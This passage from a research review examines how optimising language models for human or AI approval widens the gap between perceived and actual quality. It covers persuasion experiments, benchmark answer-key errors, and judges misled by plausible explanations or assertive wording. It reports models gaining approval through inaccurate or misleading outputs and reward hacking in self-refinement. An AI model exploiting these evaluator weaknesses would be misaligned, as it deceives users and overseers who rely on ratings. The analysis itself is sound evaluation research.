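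The contrast between the two methods is the most informative part of the design, because the models, issues, participants and fact-checks were otherwise comparable. If training on persuasive material always reduced accuracy, imitation should have reduced it too. Selection chooses the reply with the highest predicted opinion change, and that score doesn't measure truth, so it chooses a reply with a false claim whenever the reward model predicts that reply will be more persuasive. Imitation copies the examples, so its accuracy depends on theirs.

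Fine-tuning may have raised accuracy mainly by teaching Llama to talk like GPT-4o, a more accurate model. Judging by the published sample sizes, GPT-4o wrote about three quarters of the conversations eligible for the imitation set. In the first experiment, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama and 69% for the smaller one. Training another copy of Llama on randomly chosen GPT-4o conversations would test this explanation.

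Imitation's small effect on persuasion is less surprising. One person's opinion can shift for many reasons unrelated to the conversation, so the top quarter probably included many conversations that were lucky rather than unusually persuasive. The reward model could average out this luck because it also learned from the unsuccessful conversations.

The two methods did not interfere with each other's effect on persuasion, and Llama with both was about 2.6 points more persuasive than with neither. If their effects on accuracy also add up, it was about 2.7 points more accurate as well. A system can therefore become more persuasive and more accurate at once, although selection still makes it less accurate than it would otherwise have been.

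Selection had a much smaller effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively. In the third experiment, choosing the best of 20 replies raised the persuasive effect of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 by an average of 0.80 points and had no detectable effect on accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

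### Two versions of GPT-4o

The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o trained by OpenAI rather than by the researchers, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025, shortly before April's sycophantic update. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower, a much larger drop than the researchers' reward model had caused.

The two figures cover slightly different sets of conversations, because only the persuasion figure includes replies chosen by the reward model. Without those replies, the newer version was 3.15 points more persuasive than the older one, with an effect of 11.8 points against 8.6, but it was less accurate, at 76% against 89%.

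This looks like the reward-model result on a larger scale, but it cannot show that training for persuasion caused the fall. With Llama, the researchers knew exactly what differed between the conditions, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between the versions, and nothing indicates that persuasion was a target. The newer version might have learned to give longer and more detailed answers because users liked them, or different training data might have changed both its style and what it knew. The two differences could also have had separate causes.

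The comparison shows that an ordinary model update can make a chatbot both more persuasive and less accurate. Someone who measured only how much users came to agree with the chatbot would have recorded an improvement.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

A model might persuade better because it says false things, which it can tailor to the argument. Or it might persuade better because it makes more claims, with more of them wrong as a by-product of going beyond what it knows well.

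Several results favor the by-product explanation. The researchers instructed the models to use different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, at 2.29 points more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Asking for facts also made the claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% with this instruction and 78% with the others.

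However, larger losses in accuracy did not bring larger gains in persuasion. In the third experiment, asking GPT-4.5 for facts lowered its accuracy by 10 points and raised its persuasive effect by 5.0. For Grok-3, accuracy fell by about 28 points and persuasion rose by only 2.8. If false claims caused the gains in persuasion, Grok-3 should have gained more than GPT-4.5.

In a more direct test, the larger Llama received an instruction to use made-up information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to supply facts, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points and changed the persuasive effect by −0.73 points (95% interval −1.74 to 0.28). The instruction did not make the model more persuasive, but it increased inaccuracy so little that the experiment cannot show how persuasive a model would be if it lied freely and well.

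The last piece of evidence is a regression that compares all the experimental conditions. Let *N* be the average number of claims per conversation in a condition and *N*_wrong the number of those that were inaccurate. The researchers fitted

$$\text{opinion change} = b_0 + b_1 N + b_2 N_{\text{wrong}}$$

One more accurate claim raises only *N*, so it is associated with *b*₁ more points of opinion change. One more inaccurate claim raises both counts, so it is associated with *b*₁ + *b*₂ more points. If inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, *b*₂ would be positive.

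| | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | One more accurate claim | One more inaccurate claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 0.49 | −0.35 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Third experiment | 0.31 | −0.30 | +0.31 | +0.01 |

In both experiments, *b*₂ was negative, though in the second this could be due to chance. The third experiment's figures are consistent with accurate claims persuading people and inaccurate ones having no effect, but they don't establish this, because the researchers did not assign the number of false claims at random and the conditions differed in other ways. Such figures can be misleading. In one set of conversations in the first experiment, each inaccurate claim was associated with 2.24 points *less* persuasion, probably because that experiment included very small models that were both unpersuasive and often wrong. The regression gives no sign that false claims increased persuasion, but it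 cannot establish that people recognized them as false.

The number of claims does not explain everything either. At 0.30 points per claim, the 1.15 claims that the reward model added would account for only about 0.35 of its 2.32 points, or 0.56 at the second experiment's rate of 0.49. The reward model must have rewarded something else, perhaps better-chosen facts or a more convincing tone, but the fact-checks do not show what it was.

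Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of AI model, instruction and training. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. In their earlier preprint, the researchers reported 22.1 claims and 29.7%, but the main persuasion and accuracy results are the same in both versions.

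### Later experiments

No one appears to have repeated the comparison between selection and imitation with fact-checks. The closest later study, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite pattern for persuasion. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further preference training, with a variant of DPO on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments, added only 0.03.

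This is some reason not to assume that optimizing for effect always beats imitation, but the two studies are hard to compare. Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts instead of conversations, and their preference training changed the model's weights instead of choosing among its replies. Their imitation stage also started from a model trained on conspiracy theories, which may have left more room for improvement. GPT-4's texts in their study moved readers no more than a neutral text did, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about six points in the *Science* study. Dalmiere and colleagues measured attitude change, so their results do not bear on accuracy.

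*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments. Conversations with more explicit sources and numbers did not shift attitudes more, while those that urged people to act did. This evidence is correlational, like the regression on inaccurate claims, but it suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of factual claims in a conversation.

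Questions with right answers make it easier to test whether people resist false claims. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models were somewhat more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.060). Even if true claims do have an advantage, models can still persuade people of false ones, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates.

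The political experiments could also measure this if, after each conversation, researchers showed participants a few of its claims and asked which were true. Comparing the answers with the fact-checks would give a false positive rate with and without the reward model, which would show whether selecting for persuasion also makes false claims easier to believe.

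## How reliable the standards of truth are

A language model fact-checked the political claims, and it makes mistakes, as does every other truth standard in these experiments. Random errors mostly add noise to the measured perceived-actual gap. Errors that the standard shares with the evaluator are worse, because training can exploit them to raise both scores without improving the outputs, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

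### Answer keys

GSM8K, the set of school math problems behind several of these experiments, has few wrong answers in its key but a fair number of bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited 300 of its problems along with samples from 14 other benchmarks. They gave each problem to several leading models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. Of the 300 GSM8K problems, one had a wrong answer in the key and 26 were badly written. In one of these, ten cattle stalls become twenty halfway through.

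That is 9% of the sample, and the true share may be higher because the method misses any flawed problem for which all the models give the keyed answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found more invalid GSM8K problems that the audit had missed, though its count also includes grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

Errors on this scale cannot explain Zhou's result. If 9% of the test problems are flawed, they can shift measured accuracy by at most nine points, but the gap after self-play was 74 points. The same problems were in the test before training, so their flaws are unlikely to have caused a change.

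Harder and more specialized benchmarks have more errors:

- *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of tasks from BIRD, which asks models to turn plain-language questions into database queries.
- Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, with subject experts and repeated attempts by several models.
- The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists changes to a benchmark of very difficult math problems. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's FrontierMath Audit Found Errors in 42% of Problems* describes the audit behind them as AI-assisted.
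- For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical questions, and a second reviewer with instructions to defend the key rechecked every objection.
- *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) covers cybersecurity questions, which a model with web search checked against authoritative sources.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | How the auditors chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
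| GSM8K | 300 | At random | 27 flawed (9%) |
| BIRD | 200 | At random | 68 wrong (34%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | All | 1,143 repaired, 689 undecided |
| FrontierMath | 350 | All | 135 corrected, 12 removed (42%) |
| Medical questions | 612 | Mostly ones that models missed or disagreed on | 125 flawed (20%) |
| Cybersecurity questions | About 1,000 | At least half the models chose the same unkeyed answer | 238 wrong keys (24%) |

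The medical and cybersecurity percentages are poor estimates of the error rates across those whole benchmarks, because the auditors checked items where they expected errors. Some flaws also leave the answer key correct. For example, some repairs to Humanity's Last Exam changed only the explanation, which does not affect scores.

When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong, but their agreement is not reliable enough to correct it. In the cybersecurity audit, the key was right on 65% of the questions where at least half the models agreed on another answer. In the medical audit, there were 94 questions where no model matched the key and at least eight of the twelve models gave the same other answer. The key or the question was found to be faulty in 59 of them.

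Some supposed errors are also open to argument. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. Test-takers must say how often the second model accepts a draft if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is right in theory, but an engineer measuring a real system might prefer the original answer.

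The auditors' error rate seems low where someone has checked it. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), an audit of a security benchmark, reviewers rechecked the cases behind 90 of 1,400 audit labels without seeing the labels, and two labels changed as a result. Automatic screening is much weaker. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), statistical signals picked out only two to four of the nine flaws that experts had found in 373 multiple-choice questions.

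Correcting the errors affects some benchmarks much more than others. Removing the 125 medical questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the repairs raised accuracy by an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. Part of that rise could be an artifact of the repair process, because the reviewers consulted models' answers, although experts made the final decisions.

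Programs can avoid many errors by computing each answer from the numbers they put into the question. For *VeRA* (2026), experts checked 220 new versions of competition problems, nearly all of them made this way, and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. But when the same approach produced harder problems, only 1,733 of 2,299 passed the first check. Researchers measuring the gap have to move to harder questions as models improve, because a policy that is nearly always right leaves little room for a gap, and those harder questions have the least reliable answer keys.

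### Unit tests

Tests can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones, and auditors usually find only the kind of error they look for. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that decide whether a fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop relying on it. OpenAI's auditors had examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

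According to a summary by theorydelta, the tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138 audited problems, for example because they required function names that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they tested features that the description left out. The 59.4% of audited problems found to be faulty comes to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

OpenAI's auditors started from a model's failures, so they were well placed to find tests that reject correct code, but not tests that pass faulty code. Finding the latter requires running stronger tests on programs that have already passed. *Arctic-SWE* and Zhang's study both report how many tasks had tests that could let faulty programs pass. That number can be high even when the share of faulty programs that pass is low, because few programs may have the faults that a task's tests miss.

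Adding tests does not remove the problem either, because the new tests can be wrong, as some of Zhang's were.

Tests that reject sound programs lower measured accuracy and make the gap look too large, while tests that pass faulty programs raise it and make the gap look too small. Wen and colleagues used an average of 34 tests per problem, which should catch more faulty programs than three tests would, but nobody has measured how many faulty programs still passed.

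### Gold reward models and automated fact-checkers

There is no answer key for checking reward models and fact-checkers, so researchers compare them with other judges. The two gold reward models that Wang and colleagues used preferred the same answer in 91.4% of 444 pairs. Their two AI judges agreed with the combined gold score on 85.4% and 86.4% of the pairs.

A third judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. But when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, it often picked the same position both times, and they treated those cases as abstentions. Counting each abstention as half an agreement lowers the figure to about 79%.

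None of these figures measures accuracy, because a judge and the gold score may both be wrong when they agree, and either may be wrong when they disagree. Both gold models also belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so some of their 91.4% agreement may come from their similarity rather than their accuracy.

To test the model used as a fact-checker in the persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professionals to score 198 messages from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The professionals' average score correlated with the model's at 0.84 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88). This is good agreement, but it probably overstates the model's reliability. The researchers picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly over the whole scale, whereas the average claim in the study scored 77. A wide spread raises the correlation because it is easier to tell a mostly false message from a mostly true one than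 to rank two mostly true ones. The correlation would also still be 0.84 if the model had scored every message ten points too high, so it doesn't rule out a constant bias.

All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, without selection for persuasiveness. The validation therefore doesn't cover the replies the reward model selected, which are the ones whose accuracy was in question.

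### People as judges of the truth

Two older studies, from 2023 and 2024, reached opposite verdicts on human judgment because they used it for opposite purposes.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, treated people's scores as the truth. GPT-3.5 scored a college application essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and a second copy of the model rewrote the essay. This process ran for five rounds on each of 23 essays written by people. The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them scored each draft using the same instructions as the model. Nobody scored two drafts from the same sequence of rewrites.

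GPT-3.5 and people gave the original essays similar scores. The model's scores then rose well above the human ones, which fell in the final round. No training took place, so the inflation arose within a single conversation. When GPT-3.5 saw each draft alone, it scored the drafts much as people did, which suggests that the shared conversation caused the inflation rather than a general leniency toward AI writing. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but people's scores for its later drafts also rose.

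Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested people's judgments instead of relying on them. Language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and some with one to sound cautious. Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and their instructions told them to look facts up. The three researchers then checked a sample of 300 outputs carefully themselves. These are the shares with factual errors, leaving out refusals to answer:

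| Style of the output | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in ordinary outputs, more than half as many in cautious ones, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The researchers knew what they were testing for and concede that their checks are not strictly unbiased. Their standard may also have been stricter, but a uniformly stricter standard would not explain why the crowdworkers' figure fell for assertive outputs while the researchers' figure rose.

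The crowdworkers agreed reasonably well about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely about whether the model had refused to answer (0.94). Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because they may all have missed the same errors.

Pan and colleagues treated human judgment as the truth, while Hosking and colleagues treated it as a biased measurement. Wen and colleagues used it both ways in one experiment, since people also supplied the answer key for the reading questions. The key was a better standard than the raters' judgments because the people who supplied it had no time limit and never saw the policy's arguments.

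Pan and colleagues' annotators had less of this protection. Averaging three scores reduces random error, but if people generally overrate a polished style, all three scores will be too high.

### What random label error does

Suppose that a truth standard gives the wrong verdict on a random share *e* of outputs, whether they are right or wrong. If true accuracy is *a*, measured accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a + e(1-2a)$$

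Approval does not depend on the standard, so the measured gap is the true gap minus *e*(1 − 2*a*), where *e* is the standard's error rate and *a* is the true accuracy. The errors make the gap look too small when accuracy is below one half and too large when it is above. They cancel out when accuracy is exactly one half.

Label error can change the measured false positive rate even when it leaves the measured gap unchanged. Suppose half of 100 outputs are right, the evaluator's true positive rate *T* is 0.8, its false positive rate *F* is 0.4, and the label error rate *e* is 0.1. The standard labels 50 outputs as wrong. Of these, 45 are wrong, and the evaluator accepts 18 of them. The other five are right, and the evaluator accepts four. The measured false positive rate is therefore 22/50 = 0.44 instead of 0.40. The measured true positive rate is similarly 0.76 instead of 0.80, so label error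 lowers measured discrimination from 0.40 to 0.32 and makes the evaluator look worse than it is.

How much this matters depends on the policy's accuracy:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True gap (points) | Measured gap (points) | Measured false positive rate (true rate 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | +28 | +22 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | +10 | +10 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 82% | −14 | −6 | 0.60 |

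At 90% accuracy, half of the outputs that the standard labels as wrong are right, so the measured false positive rate is halfway between *F* and *T*. Vendrow and colleagues found this problem in practice, with label errors accounting for more than half of models' failures on most of the benchmarks they studied. Measuring false positive rates for very accurate policies therefore requires manually checking the supposed errors.

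Comparisons before and after training are more reliable. The measured change in accuracy is the true change multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, so with 10% label error a ten-point gain looks like eight. If accuracy stays flat, the measured change in the gap is exactly right. A rise in the false positive rate is slightly underestimated, so at 50% accuracy and the same label error, a true rise of 20 points would look like 18. Random label error therefore cannot have created the rises that Zhou and Wen and colleagues measured.

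Real errors do not always affect right and wrong answers equally. A wrong key to an arithmetic problem marks every right answer wrong, but it marks a wrong answer right only if the policy made the same mistake. Such errors lower measured accuracy and overstate the gap, as tests that are too strict do. Questions with two options, such as those in the reading task, are closer to the random case, because a wrong key marks every right choice wrong and every wrong choice right.

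### When training fools the standard too

Errors in the truth standard do the most damage when they grow with training. Let *h* be the share of outputs that the standard wrongly counts as right, and suppose it makes no other errors. If true accuracy is *a*, measured accuracy is *a* + *h*, and the measured gap is too small by *h*.

Suppose a policy starts with 50% accuracy and 60% approval, and *h* is zero. After training, approval is 80% and accuracy is still 50%, but the standard also marks as correct the 20 extra wrong outputs in every 100 that now fool the evaluator. Measured accuracy rises to 70%, so the measured gap stays at 10 points while the true gap grows from 10 to 30. The policy appears to have improved by 20 points, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

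Figures from Hosking and colleagues show that this can happen with real outputs. Anyone using crowdworkers as the standard would have concluded that assertive wording cut factual errors from 4.3% to 2.2%, but by the researchers' count, errors rose from 20.3% to 24.6%. The researchers used a prompt to make the outputs more assertive, but training could have a similar effect, because people gave more assertive outputs higher overall scores (correlation 0.68). A policy that learns to sound confident would get higher scores and also look more accurate to hurried human fact-checkers.

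The nearest evidence on the reliability of gold reward models comes from runs in which Wang and colleagues used the gold score in training. They no longer considered it a neutral measure in those runs, so they used AI judges instead. One policy was trained using the gold score on a random 20% of answers, and a second using it only on answers that one proxy scored much higher than the other. The first policy reached a higher final gold score (1.90 against 1.67). But the judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 71% of the time, slightly less than the 73% for the second policy.

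One would expect this if the first policy had partly learned to produce outputs that the gold models score highly. But the difference between the judges' figures is small, and the judges have biases too.

A standard of truth is most reliable when it doesn't depend on anything the policy uses to persuade evaluators. More convincing writing cannot change whether an answer matches a key or a program passes a unit test, although a policy could still learn to write programs that fail only on untested cases. Gold models, fact-checkers and people all read the text itself, so convincing writing can mislead them more easily. Their estimates of the gap are therefore more likely to be too low than estimates based on an answer key.

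Researchers can test for this risk by validating the standard on outputs from both before and after training. For the persuasion study, professionals could check a few hundred claims from replies that the reward model selected. If the automated fact-checker overrated those claims more than ordinary ones, selection lowered accuracy by more than the reported 2.2 points.

### Tasks without checkable answers

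Much of what people ask language models for, such as essays, summaries and advice, has no answer key, but there are good reasons to expect a gap there too. The evaluators in these experiments never saw the answer key, so plausible errors can mislead them whether or not one exists. In open-ended tasks, they often have even less to check an output against. In the essay study, the model's scores and people's scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation, which have fairly definite rules. For depth, detail and style, people saw no further improvement after the first rewrite or thought the later drafts were worse, while the model's scores stayed high.

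The size of the gap is harder to apply to tasks without answer keys. Persuasive writing is part of what makes an essay good, so some of the extra approval in such tasks would be deserved, whereas a persuasive argument can't make a wrong sum right. An essay or advice can also be partly right, which makes a false positive rate hard to define. Even among tasks with answer keys, the gaps Zhou measured ranged from slightly negative to 74 points, so there is no typical figure to use elsewhere.

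Experts may also disagree about what the right answer is. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, reviewers could not decide whether the answer was right for about two thirds to three quarters of those in physics, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. In mathematics they could usually decide, and 37% of the answers were wrong. Part of this difference arose because the procedure classed questions from fields with less clear-cut standards as undecided by default.

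Careful design can get experts to agree even on questions that no fact settles. *HEART-Bench* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about which of four responses a fictional character would most likely choose. Three experts who had not seen the answer key all picked the keyed response on 157 of 176 questions (89.2%), and two of the three picked it on the other 19. On average, an expert matched the key 96% of the time. But question writers can make one option clearly best, while real requests for advice rarely have a clearly best answer. Where experts agree less, a gap of a few points could simply reflect which experts the researchers hired.

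Researchers could test how well expert judgment substitutes for an answer key by using tasks that have one, such as math or reading questions. Experts with plenty of time would judge the trained policy's answers without seeing the key, and the researchers would calculate the gap once from the experts' verdicts and once from the key. If the two figures matched, the researchers would have some reason to trust the same experts on essays, which have no answer key. If the experts' figure was smaller, the difference would show how many of the policy's errors the experts, like the original evaluators, had missed.

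## How reliable the evaluators' side of the measurement is

The gap between perceived and actual quality depends on the evaluators as much as on the truth standard. Evaluators may approve too many outputs because they accept almost anything, or because they are careful but cannot spot the mistakes. With few evaluators, chance alone can also move the approval rate by several percentage points.

### Leniency and discernment

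Signal detection theory assumes that an evaluator accepts an output whenever it seems convincing enough. Right outputs seem more convincing on average, but some wrong ones seem more convincing than some right ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the theory's two measures. Sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average right output and the average wrong one on this scale, in units of their spread. It measures discernment. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the evaluator's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. It is positive for a strict evaluator and negative for a lenient one. If right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal spread, then

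$$d' = z(T) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(T) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z*(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge's true positive rate stayed at about 0.96 while its false positive rate rose from 0.651 to 0.906. After training, *z*(*T*) was almost unchanged (1.81, from 1.80), but *z*(*F*) had risen from 0.39 to 1.32. As a result, *d*′, which measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from 1.41 to 0.50. The criterion, *c*, also fell, from −1.09 to −1.56, although the steady true positive rate suggests that the judge's threshold had not moved. *c* is measured from the midpoint between right and wrong answers, which rises when wrong answers become more convincing, so it can fall even when an evaluator has not relaxed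 its standards.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The judges saw the same 84 right and 96 wrong answers alone and with a supporting explanation. The explanation was a plain justification, the step-by-step reasoning a model had written along with the answer, or a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques.

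| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Change in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% | – |
| Plain justification | +12.7 points | +10.7 points | −0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +13.8 points | +11.6 points | −0.45 |
| Persuasive rewriting | +12.5 points | +10.7 points | −0.39 |

The average *d*′ rose by only 0.04 to 0.09, and the confidence intervals included zero. The judges accepted more of both the right and wrong answers and were about as good at telling them apart. If half the answers were right, a plain justification would raise approval by about 12 points without changing the answers. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so reporting accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

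The judges became slightly stricter when the explanation was generic text unrelated to the question, and much stricter when it was taken from another question. Telling ten of the judges to be conservative raised the share of wrong answers they rejected by about a quarter on average, but the effect ranged from a 22.7-point rise for one judge to a one-point fall for another.

Individual judges also differed from the averages. With plain justifications, *d*′ rose for about half of them and fell for the rest, and two judges rejected more wrong answers than before. Cai and colleagues trained no policy, so their results show the effect of attaching explanations to fixed answers. Training a policy on approval can do more harm, as it did with Zhou's judge and with Wen and colleagues' raters, who accepted many more wrong outputs but hardly any more right ones.

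Discrimination (*T* − *F*) can fall while *d*′ stays nearly the same. One of the judges, Gemma 3-12B, accepted 71.4% of right answers and 53.1% of wrong ones without explanations, and 89.3% and 78.1% with plain justifications. Its discrimination fell from 0.18 to 0.11 and *c* fell from −0.32 to −1.01, but *d*′ barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.47. When an evaluator accepts nearly everything, both rates approach 1, so the difference between them shrinks. Discrimination determines how much approval reveals about accuracy, so anyone who relies on the ratings does lose information. The value of *d*′ suggests that a stricter threshold could recover the lost discrimination if the bell-curve assumption holds. Publishing both *T* and *F* lets readers calculate either measure.

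### One study, several verdicts

The choice of measure can change which condition looks safest. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them correct. The five conditions, with 25 people in each, differed in what accompanied the answer.

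| Shown with the answer | Accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong | *T* | *F* | *T* − *F* (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | +7.3 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | +8.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | +14.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | +16.0 |
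| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | +7.3 |

With summaries, people accepted 58.5 of every 100 answers, and 43.6% of those were wrong, so they accepted 25.5 of the 50 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 51%. With full traces, the same calculation gives 27 out of 50, or 54%. People shown full traces accepted more wrong answers, but a smaller share of what they accepted was wrong because they also accepted many more right answers. Full traces widened the gap and improved discrimination by six points each.

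Palod and colleagues call the share of accepted answers that are wrong "false trust". This share depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the user. False trust with full traces was 42%, but it would have been 15% if the model had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did in the study.

The paper's own figures do not support its conclusions that reasoning traces are persuasive without being informative, and that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, full traces raised the true positive rate by about 15 points and left the false positive rate almost unchanged. People told right answers from wrong ones as well with traces as with arguments on both sides. The main difference between those two conditions is that people shown traces were more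 lenient, which made the gap twice as large. The sample is too small to establish any of these differences firmly.

### Small samples and clustered ratings

Chance error in a false positive rate depends on the number of wrong outputs that people judged. If *n* judgments are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

In each condition, 25 people judged four wrong answers apiece, so *n* is about 100. At *F* = 0.51, the standard error is five points for one condition and about seven for the difference between two such conditions. The three-point rise from summaries to full traces therefore has a 95% interval from roughly −11 to +17 points.

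Even that interval is too narrow, because one person's judgments are not independent. Someone who trusts the first wrong answer is more likely to trust the next. If each person makes *m* judgments, and any two by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With *m* = 4 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the 100 judgments carry about as much information as 62 independent ones. The problem is worse when a few people make most of the judgments. At the same correlation, 500 judgments from ten raters carry only as much information as about 46 independent ones, so hiring more raters usually helps more than asking the same raters for more judgments. Comparing each rater with themselves, as Wen and colleagues did, cancels out much of the difference between trusting and suspicious people.

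Ratings can also cluster by question. Palod and colleagues showed everyone the same four problems and drew the other four at random, so about half of the judgments of wrong answers concern the same two answers. This makes the conditions easier to compare, but a single unusually convincing mistake could affect the results in every condition.

Detecting a modest change takes a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 50%, researchers need about 385 independent judgments of wrong outputs from each policy. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a random sample would need about 3,850 outputs to contain that many mistakes. Researchers can instead oversample wrong outputs and reweight the results when they estimate approval.

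Small samples cause a further problem for *d*′. A rater who accepts none of four wrong answers has a false positive rate of 0, and *z*(0) is minus infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard remedy, which is to add half to the count of accepted wrong answers and one to the total. This rater's rate becomes 0.5/5 = 0.10, while the rate for a rater who accepts none of 40 becomes 0.5/41 = 0.012. If the two raters have equal true positive rates, the second rater's *d*′ is almost one unit higher, partly just because that rater judged more wrong answers. Pooling many judgments gives a more stable figure.

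### Estimating accuracy from approval

If researchers know an evaluator's error rates, they can work backwards from approval to accuracy. Approval *p* equals *F* + *a*(*T* − *F*), so

$$a = \frac{p - F}{T - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening, where a test's positive rate differs from the true rate of disease for the same reason. With *p* = 0.70, *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3, accuracy is 0.40/0.60, or 67%. If training has raised *F* to 0.6, accuracy at the same 70% approval rate is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

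The error rates themselves come from a limited number of outputs with known answers, and the confidence interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the approximate variance

$$\frac{1}{(T-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0} + a^2\frac{T(1-T)}{m_1}\right]$$

for *n* verdicts on the policy's outputs and a calibration set of *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ right outputs. They also make small adjustments for limited samples. In simulations with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3, their 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on raw approval almost never did, except at a few values of accuracy.

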